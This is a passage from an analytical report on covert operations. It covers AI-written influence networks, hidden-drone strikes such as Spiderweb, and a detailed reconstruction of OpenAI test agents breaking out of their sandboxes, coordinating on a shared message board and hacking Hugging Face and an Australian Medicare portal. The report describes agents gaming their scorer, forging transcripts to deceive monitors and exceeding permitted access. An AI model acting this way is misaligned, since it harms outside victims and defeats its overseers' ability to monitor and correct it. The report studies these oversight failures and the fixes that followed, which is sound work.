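Anthropic describes a commercial network with about 70 invented news websites, matching accounts on X and more than 250 commenting accounts. The operators used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, often rewriting real stories with opposite slants for different audiences. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and the company put the network in Category Two. Anthropic says it intervened before the network could build an audience. But the operators registered the websites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers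 accounts it shut down from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least a few months to find readers.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns of probable Chinese origin whose operators used ChatGPT to pose as ordinary Americans. One group claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI rated the second campaign Category One and found no evidence that either had spread far beyond its own accounts.

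The operation with the widest reach in Anthropic's report used a radio station. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare pro-Russian stories that looked like local journalism, and Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the material daily. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. Claude made the stories cheaper to produce, but the audience came from the station, which the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created in 2017. The operator therefore did not need fake personas to attract listeners.

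These cases are a biased sample. AI companies can see campaigns while the operators are still writing, and can stop them before anyone reads the result. They may never detect a campaign run on an open-weight model. The companies also benefit from reporting that their safeguards work. The cases are good evidence that text that is easy to produce does not attract readers by itself, but they do not rule out a successful campaign that nobody has discovered.

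Low public engagement also doesn't show that an operation aimed at a few people has failed, since it could succeed with a single reply. Anthropic found that an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters and offer them money for information. The operator's aims matched those of Chinese state security.

### Why exposure can hurt real citizens

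Investigators often find fake accounts because their operators took shortcuts. On 11 September 2025, the websites in the commercial network published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. The websites also shared hosting, and most of the commenting accounts were created in the same two months. Agents that varied their wording and timing would leave fewer of these signs.

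Investigators may find a network without being able to identify its sponsor. Anthropic traced the websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles and found no evidence that a government had directed them. Investigators may also have no provider records to examine, since OpenAI says China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported in August 2025 that the US government was pulling back from exposing influence campaigns, which leaves more of the work to companies and researchers.

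A bigger difficulty is that real citizens also coordinate. Supporters of a local protest may join a platform in the same week, share the same article and copy one another's slogans. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could learn to imitate these patterns. A detector strict enough to catch such a swarm would also flag genuine campaigners. Because real users greatly outnumber personas in most discussions, even a small error rate would wrongly flag many people.

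In the data-centre campaign, the operators linked to legitimate news stories and repeated a complaint that many Americans make sincerely. A resident who posted the same story with the same hashtag could easily look like one of their personas. OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate, but the company depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public regards their opponents. Foreign accounts' use of an argument is not evidence that the argument is false or that other people who make it are foreign agents.

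A person wrongly accused of being an AI persona may lose an account, an audience and a reputation. To prove they are human, they may have to give a platform identity documents, which a dissident writing under a false name cannot safely do. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to make false accusations to discredit opponents. They also warn that if readers stop trusting unknown accounts, attention will shift to celebrities and officials, and ordinary citizens will find it harder to be heard. A sponsor who wants to spread distrust may welcome the exposure of its own personas, because it gives readers a reason to doubt other accounts.

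They recommend that platforms look for coordinated behaviour without judging whether an opinion is true, and allow public audits of their detectors. Users could choose to see warnings that briefly explain why a post looks suspicious. A warning does less harm than deleting an account, since the person can keep posting and readers can judge the reasons. But operators could try to trigger warnings on their opponents' posts.

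Labels would have done little to help the Iranian activist whose identity the agent copied. The operation used its impersonation accounts to send a false news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anyone who later learned of the deception would have reason to doubt his genuine messages too.

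## Attack drones hidden in civilian lorries and buildings

On 1 June 2025, in an operation Ukraine calls Spiderweb, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from lorries parked nearby. The lorries had carried the drones across Russia under the roofs of wooden cabins, apparently without the drivers' knowledge. Twelve days later Israel attacked Iran with drones it had secretly placed inside the country. Like an AI-run persona, a hidden drone has to look ordinary until it is used, but someone also has to smuggle it in, keep it charged and place it near the target.

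### Eighteen months of preparation

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) set up a logistics company in Chelyabinsk, Russia, and rented an office and warehouses near the local FSB office. It bought five lorries and hired drivers, who carried ordinary cargo to make the business look genuine. The SBU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* summarises an interview in which Vasyl Maliuk, then head of the agency, gave these details.

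A couple living in Chelyabinsk assembled the drones. Magyar Hírlap's *Részeg sofőrök miatt csúszott az akció* (2025), a Hungarian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, identifies the couple as Artem Timofeyev, a former DJ, and his wife Katerina, a tattoo artist. The SBU gave them lie-detector tests before trusting them with the job. Smugglers brought in the parts separately. Each drone carried 1.6 kilograms of explosive, and the cabins had batteries and solar panels to keep the drones charged even at minus 40 degrees. Maliuk said the power supplies, which were under sanctions, made it especially hard to get the equipment into Russia.

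The drones were ready by late April, and the SBU wanted to strike before 9 May. But the drivers kept disappearing on drinking sprees over Easter and the May holidays. "We really lost a month," Maliuk said, according to *Those Who Work in the Shadows*, an account by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. After the lorries finally left, a roof slipped and one driver saw the drones. He phoned the man who had hired him to ask what they were. Maliuk invented a story about equipment for watching hunting grounds, and the driver believed it because he could see no explosives.

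*Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, reports that one lorry never reached its target, the Ukrainka air base in Russia's far east, because its munitions exploded on the way, killing the driver. This accident may explain why the SBU says it delivered 150 drones but used only 117 in the attack. If the five lorries carried equal loads, losing one would have left 120 drones.

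### Pilots in Ukraine and software on the drones

The weapons were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, pilots in Ukraine launched them simultaneously, including some at a base 4,300 kilometres away. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said every drone had its own pilot. The control signals reportedly travelled over Russia's mobile phone network.

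The claim that AI helped comes from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), whose *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* describes a combination of "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention". It says that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that the warhead went off automatically when the drone reached a designated target. The military news site TWZ could not confirm this.

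The claim is plausible, because Ukrainian pilots also use such software at the front. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) describes systems that analyse a drone's video and steer it to the target after jamming cuts off the pilot. But with one system covered by Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the pilot has to fly the drone fairly close to the target before the software can take over, so the attack may fail if the signal drops too early. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that such drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

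According to the SBU, people chose the bases and the aircraft, and software helped some drones finish the flight. A drone that follows a stored route is not an AI agent, because it does not work out new steps towards a goal.

### Forty-one aircraft or about a dozen

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) says the drones hit 41 aircraft worth more than $7 billion. On 4 June 2025 it said the drones had destroyed "most of them", but in a separate statement, titled *June 1, 2025*, it claimed that all 41 "were destroyed".

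Satellite images support a much lower number of destroyed aircraft. TWZ examined the bases one at a time in *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025). The Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 are bombers, the An-12 is a transport aircraft, and the A-50 is a radar plane.

| Air base | Damage TWZ found in images |
|---|---|
| Belaya | Three Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 destroyed |
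| Olenya | Burn marks from five aircraft, including at least three Tu-95MS and probably an An-12 |
| Ivanovo | Drones reached two A-50s, but no proof that they destroyed either |
| Dyagilevo | No obvious damage |
| Ukrainka | No clear evidence of damage |

TWZ concluded that Ukraine had destroyed 10 bombers and probably an 11th. The analysis site Tochnyi also counted 11. A senior NATO official said about 40 aircraft were damaged, including 10 to 13 destroyed, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* gives higher figures of 15 confirmed by satellite and up to 23 in drone footage.

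Images can miss shrapnel holes, and Russia cleared away wreckage and parked other aircraft in the empty spaces. Ukraine may therefore have hit about 40 aircraft, in line with the NATO official's estimate, but no independent evidence supports the claim that it destroyed 41. Some of the aircraft it hit may have had little military value, since at least one A-50 appeared to be missing engines.

Russian investigators put the damage at 2 billion roubles ($23.7 million), about one three-hundredth of Ukraine's figure. This is hard to believe, because it would value eleven strategic bombers at roughly $2 million each. Russia cannot replace the two types of bomber it lost because production ended decades ago. If 10 to 15 aircraft were destroyed, Ukraine used eight to twelve drones for each one.

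### Israel's drones in Iran and Russia's claims of 2026

Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, reportedly spent months smuggling parts for hundreds of small drones into Iran in suitcases, lorries and shipping containers. *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, compares this with Spiderweb. Ynet's *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals* cites an Israeli security source who described a drone base near Tehran and further weapons in concealed vehicles.

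On 13 June 2025 these drones struck air-defence radars and communications to prepare for a much larger attack. Minutes later, more than 200 Israeli fighter aircraft began bombing over 100 targets, according to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*. That afternoon the Israeli government released footage of the Mossad's operation. *Mossad's explosive drone mission deep inside Iran* (Shoval, 2025) describes it as showing Israeli personnel operating the drones. Israel therefore seems to have kept people close to the targets, whereas Ukraine's pilots were thousands of kilometres away. Most of what is known about the preparation comes from Israeli officials and unnamed sources, so the evidence for it is weaker than for Spiderweb.

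The main cases reported in 2026 are attacks that the FSB says it prevented. In July it said it had seized 24 drones meant for two air bases, including Ukrainka. According to *FSB Prevents Massive Ukrainian FPV Drone Attack on Russian Airfields* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Ukrainian agents had allegedly driven the drones across Russia in car trailers with false floors, under household appliances, and assembled them in rented garages. In October the FSB said it had stopped an attack with nine drones on an airfield in Voronezh. People in Ukraine were to steer them over the internet in the final phase, according to Sputnik's *FSB Shuts Down Ukrainian Drone Plot Targeting Voronezh Military Airfield* (2026).

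No independent source has confirmed either claim, and the FSB has an obvious interest in announcing successes after failing to stop Spiderweb. Even if both claims are accurate, the operations they describe also depended on smugglers and, in the October case, on human pilots.

### How long the weapons waited, and who claimed them

Spiderweb shows that armed drones can pass as civilian freight and strike thousands of kilometres inside a country. It is weaker evidence that they can wait unattended for long, because the finished drones spent about a month in Chelyabinsk, where SBU personnel could maintain them, and only a few days on the road. The drones in Iran reportedly waited for months, but operators seem to have been nearby there too. Neither operation provides evidence of an AI agent choosing its own target.

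Israel and Ukraine prepared their attacks in secret, but Israel published footage on the day of its attack and Ukraine's SBU released its own within three days. Publicity was part of the purpose for Ukraine, which wanted to "shatter the illusion of security" in Russia. A sponsor that stayed silent would lose some of that effect but could avoid retaliation.

Investigators would have had plenty of evidence even if Ukraine had said nothing. By 2 June the press had identified the owner of four of the lorries. Drones burn up in an attack, but lorry purchases and warehouse leases leave records, as do the people who sign for them.

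### What more autonomy would change

A drone that could find and attack a target without an operator would need no control signal. Defenders could not stop it by jamming that signal or switching off the mobile network, and they would lose the warning that a burst of radio traffic can give. The drone would still need a trigger, such as a clock, a sensor or a brief message.

It would also have to recognise its target without help. TWZ notes that Russian crews lay tyres across the wings of their aircraft to confuse weapons that identify targets by comparing them with stored images. A pilot can usually make out a bomber under the tyres, but software trained on photographs of uncovered aircraft may miss it. Telling an active aircraft from one without engines would be harder still, and even Ukraine's pilots seem to have attacked aircraft without engines.

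If the drones flew without an operator, investigators would have no connection to trace back to a control room. Evidence of smuggling, purchases and leases would remain, as would any surviving parts, but parts can mislead. The FSB said the 24 drones it seized in July had control modules from Britain, the United States, Canada and Sweden. Those modules would identify the suppliers but not the state that sent the drones.

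The largest change might be that drones could stay hidden for longer. If no pilots had to stand by, a state could hide drones in peacetime and withdraw its agents months or years before using them. During that time, batteries could fail, roofs could leak, landlords could inspect their buildings, and bombers could move to other bases. When the driver found the drones, Maliuk was able to save the operation with a made-up explanation over the phone, but nobody would be available to do this for unattended drones.

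A longer wait also makes the sponsor more likely to change its mind. If two countries agreed a ceasefire, drones without a radio link might attack anyway, because nobody could call them off. The Army would have the same difficulty with an ECHOTRIBBLE agent inside an air-gapped network. An attack that nobody had ordered would be especially dangerous against targets like those in Spiderweb, since the SBU itself describes the bombers as part of Russia's nuclear forces. An expiry date would reduce the danger if the timer worked.

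### The limits that physical goods put on scale

The main difficulty in a hidden drone attack is getting armed drones into position without anyone noticing. Delivering 150 drones for Spiderweb took a year and a half, a working company and five lorries. Manufacturing is less of a constraint, since Ukraine and Russia each use millions of drones a year.

The SBU's figures imply about 30 drones per lorry and 240 kilograms of explosive in total. At the same rates, a million hidden drones would need about 33,000 lorries and 1,600 tonnes of explosive. A billion would need 33 million lorries and 1.6 million tonnes. These are extrapolations from a single operation. Smaller drones or bigger vehicles would reduce the totals, but not plausibly by enough to make a hidden force of a billion drones possible.

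Secrecy becomes harder to keep long before that. Suppose, for illustration, that each lorry has a 2 per cent chance of discovery, independent of the others. All of them would get through about 90 per cent of the time with five lorries, about 36 per cent with fifty, and almost never with 500. In practice, one discovery could lead the police to search for the rest.

Autonomy would remove only some of this work. Software could replace the pilots, and machines might help with smuggling. According to the FSB's July account, larger drones and balloons carried equipment over the border into Bryansk. People would still have to rent buildings, assemble weapons and deal with absent drivers. Former SBU officers, who have an interest in saying so, told UNN that technology cannot replace agents in enemy territory, and Spiderweb supports their claim.

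Copied software needs no lorry, explosives or border crossing, but it needs computing power and brings its own problems of control. Physical operations can still do great damage on a smaller scale. Ukraine destroyed about a dozen aircraft with 117 drones, which is why Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) calls the use of cheap drones a "blueprint" that other states should consider in their defences.

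### Civilians under suspicion

Russia held the four surviving lorry drivers for more than a year on charges of terrorism and trafficking explosives. Investigators compiled over 90 volumes of material, but prosecutors refused to approve the indictment because they found no direct evidence of guilt. A Moscow court released the men on 16 September 2026, according to The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb attacks* (2026), although the investigators were still contesting the prosecutors' decision. The drivers say they called the police and tried to shoot down the drones.

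The SBU benefited from using drivers who did not know what they were carrying, because they could not betray the plan and had no reason to look nervous at a checkpoint. But this exposed the drivers to the explosives and to arrest, while the SBU's own agents had left Russia before the lorries set off for the bases.

Other drivers bear some of that burden because their lorries look the same. To find the Spiderweb drones, inspectors would have had to open the roof of each cabin. If the FSB's July account is true, they would also have to unload trailers of household appliances and lift the floors. Doing this on every road near an air base would delay many legitimate deliveries and find very few weapons.

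The FSB says it stopped the 2026 attacks through advance intelligence and surveillance. These methods spare most drivers but can direct suspicion at people with connections abroad. The Russian woman it accused in the Voronezh case was allegedly recruited while staying in Ukraine in 2022, and many other Russians have family or former homes there.

Stronger shelters would put more of the burden of defence on the air force. Tochnyi found that a drone that hit an earth-covered shelter at Belaya left only superficial burn marks.

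## The Hugging Face break-in and the supervision of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, without OpenAI knowing. This was an accident during a company test, not a military operation, and nobody had told the agents to do it. It is the best-documented case of a large group of agents acting without their operator's knowledge.

The two main accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

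### Two months of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

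Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. But all the sandboxes could fetch software from one internal store, which gave the agents a route to one another and eventually to the internet.

The agents had begun using the store this way during training. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

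On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the test, saying there was no need. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store. Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store, then rebuilt it and blocked the flaw. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next evening agents had set up a new message board.

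### From the break-in to its discovery

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal internal information. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also copied private data and four private code repositories.

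At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, after its AI-assisted monitoring had connected a series of suspicious signals.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous agent system but named no operator and said the company did not know which model the agents used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

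Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into the company's own research systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that earlier agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By then it was 20 July, nine days after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

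OpenAI's staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alarm on 19 July. OpenAI therefore had not lost control in the strict sense, since it could still stop its agents, but for nine days it did not know that it needed to. Stopping one group of agents also did not undo what that group had done. Some of the agents that triggered the alarm ran on a different model, and they had regained administrator access using keys that the earlier group left in the store.

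### A motive based on a mistake

OpenAI first thought the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation after Hugging Face published its own review later that month.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their attempts would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the code that counts as proof of success in any ExploitGym task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would also read their logs to check that they had obtained the code by the intended method.

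The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' logs. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI did not check their logs in this way, so they could have earned a perfect score by submitting the codes they already had. An investigator who saw only the damage to Hugging Face could hardly have guessed this motive. Mandiant linked APT1 to China partly because its victims matched Chinese interests, but such reasoning is less reliable when agents choose a victim for reasons their operator does not share.

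Impossible tasks seem to have started the search for ways to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents' instructions allowed only one specific method of attack. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

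### Coordination without a human order

An agent started the main message board after judging its task impossible. It could create folders in the store, and other agents could read their names, so it put a request for help in a folder's name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others, although no person had ordered the agents to cooperate. It sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with it.

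The agents also developed rules under which one could be the "owner" of a shared resource, ask others to "hold" while it worked, or "veto" a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work well. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

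Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could give the other agents information. Training may partly explain this. OpenAI had taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it later found that agents had sometimes improvised other channels during training and earned rewards for it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training.

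The agents rarely restrained one another. Of the 533 that were active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. One refused because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked computer. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered reporting the activity to a person or someone outside, but none did.

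### Which supervision failed

OpenAI's containment depended too heavily on the software store. Many agents shared one password for the store, and a flaw in it could let agents out of every sandbox that used it. The repair in early July closed one route, but agents soon exploited another, previously unknown flaw.

The alarms worked fairly well, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Responders identified the message board in late June, but the leaders of incident response did not understand its significance when they approved repairs a week later. They dealt with the damaged software and then restarted the agents that had damaged it.

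OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage, but it had mostly used this software on agents that wrote code for its staff. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim was made in hindsight and Wijk and colleagues did not test it, but it is plausible because the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning.

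People could not have supervised the board by reading it. It received 70,000 messages and files over five days, about ten a minute, and many of them used abbreviations that the investigators struggled to interpret.

### The records and their gaps

The reconstruction was possible because the agents had left most of their communication in one place on their operator's system. OpenAI preserved about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and had transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware.

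The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, so the investigators used AI agents to read them, spending about $400,000 in computing credits supplied by OpenAI. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that took some time to notice, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted.

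The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such forgeries. All the forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seem to have wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people. But subtler forgeries might have escaped notice. An operator that relies on its agents' logs needs to keep a copy that the agents cannot change.

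### Twelve weeks from the Medicare breach to a warning

In a second case, on 18 June, OpenAI had asked a single internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on the morning of 19 June local time.

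The agent read internal program files and settings, and it created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI discovered the breach during the review it began after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the message until the following afternoon. The email's contents took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

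| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after up to 55 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September, after 84 days |
| Victim noticed the breach itself | Yes, by 13 July | No |

The last row probably explains much of the difference. Hugging Face's disclosure gave OpenAI something to compare with its own findings, while nobody in Australia was looking for an intruder. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

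Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. That could explain only the wait after OpenAI discovered the breach, which was at least 29 of the 84 days.

Finding such cases afterwards is expensive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents.

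### What a covert operator could expect

OpenAI had extensive records and a strong reason to find out what its agents had done, and in the Hugging Face case the victim was willing to compare evidence. Finding out still took nine days in one case and up to eight weeks in the other. A covert operator could not ask a victim whether two stolen passwords looked familiar without revealing its own role. It would also have far fewer records to search if its agents deleted themselves and rarely reported, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to do.

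A military operator would have an advantage over OpenAI because it would expect its agents to attack and would presumably assign people to follow them. GTG-1002's operators knew about each break-in because they had to approve it. OpenAI's staff had not ordered an attack and were not looking for one. A covert operator would therefore probably learn quickly about the attacks it planned, but much later, if ever, about an agent that strayed into the systems of a hospital or a neutral country.

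Several features of the Hugging Face case do not carry over directly. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, many of them on tasks they could not solve, and they shared a store where they could find one another. Agents spread across separate victims' networks would find it harder to make contact. Most of the agents OpenAI launched also never joined the board. If it launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 that joined were at most 6 per cent.

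The relaxed safeguards are harder to dismiss. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents attacked systems outside the test less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. Armed forces could give their agents similar instructions about what to leave alone, but they could not use filters that block hacking and would probably also want their agents to be persistent. Moreover, the Medicare agent was not taking a hacking test.

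In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) compares the Hugging Face case with three incidents at Anthropic, in which models reached real organisations from a test that their instructions described as an offline simulation. He concludes that the environment where an agent runs is part of the security boundary. OpenAI could rebuild its environment after the accident, but a state that releases agents into an adversary's network cannot rebuild that network.

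### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the software store from the research system its agents had used. By 25 July, it had also stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack. Its high-risk agents must now run in more strongly isolated sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, and they may not reach the internet directly or through another service.

OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and tests, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew about the message board but let the test continue. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, and new rules will specify who can order a pause.

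These measures seem to have shortened the delay without preventing every breach. OpenAI now promises to notify victims before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing live monitoring had let the company warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That hack took place in the week before he testified, more than two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

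## What it would take to manage a billion agents

OpenAI took nine days to find out that about 700 of its agents had attacked another company. Some forecasters expect the world to have more than a billion agents before 2030. Nobody has managed close to that many agents, so all calculations for a billion are extrapolated from much smaller groups.

### Accounts, deployed agents and agents at work

The best-known forecasts come from IDC, which sells market research to the technology industry. IDC (2025) projected that more than a billion "actively deployed" agents would exist worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, which implies about 25 million that year. Another IDC study predicted 1.3 billion by 2028. Microsoft sponsored that study, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI*, and sells Agent 365, a product for managing agents. Large forecasts help sell such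 products, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

A deployed agent may do nothing for most of the day. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) presents IDC's estimate that a billion agents would perform 217 billion actions and use 3.7 trillion tokens a day. That is about 3,700 tokens per agent, which an agent writing 20 tokens a second would use in about three minutes. On average, only about two million of the billion agents would be working at any moment.

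IDC's token figure is probably far too low, since it works out to only 17 tokens per action. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 alone was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. But the distinction between deployed and working agents doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Registered accounts are an even weaker measure. About 17,000 people held the 1.5 million accounts on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of accounts had passed 1.6 million by early February. *Hacking Moltbook*, a study of the site's exposed database by the security company Wiz, explains that anyone could have registered millions of agents with a simple script, and that Moltbook could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. The database held just 4,060 private conversations, which suggests that many of the accounts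 did very little.

The need for computing power and supervision depends mostly on the number of agents working at once, which is much smaller than the total number of agents. Anthropic has roughly 30,000 agents working at once, and OpenAI had tens of thousands running during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A billion would be more than 30,000 times Anthropic's number.

Epoch AI has also estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could support, by comparing the tokens it generates with the amount of text or thought a person gets through in a working day. The estimate was about 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, so even the top of the range is less than a third of a billion.

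It is therefore easy to register a billion agents or to fake that count, and a billion deployed agents that are mostly idle is plausible around the end of the decade. Having a billion agents all working at once would be harder.

### Chips and electricity

The computing cost depends mainly on the size of the model and how fast each agent writes. To produce one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Suppose the model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, and each agent writes 20 tokens a second:

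1 billion agents × 20 tokens × 60 billion operations = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second

An Nvidia H100 chip can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second using 16-bit numbers. At 30 per cent of that speed, a realistic rate, the agents would need 4 million chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically uses about twice the combined rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Running 4 million H100s would therefore take 5.6 gigawatts.

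The world has enough hardware to run a billion agents, which would need a quarter of the chips in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. But no single AI developer had enough at that time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user, had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power.

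The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the number of chips. If each agent worked for only 1 per cent of the day, and their working times were spread evenly, they would need a hundredth as many chips. A model that used 300 billion parameters, the upper end of Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5, would need ten times as many.

More seriously, the calculation counts only what the agents write. An agent also has to read its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps, often many thousands of tokens for each short reply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) included this reading when it modelled the performance of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, and checked its calculations against measurements from real systems. It estimated how fast all the Nvidia Blackwell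 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could serve requests of different lengths. These results can be converted into the number of agents the chips could run if each agent wrote 20 tokens a second.

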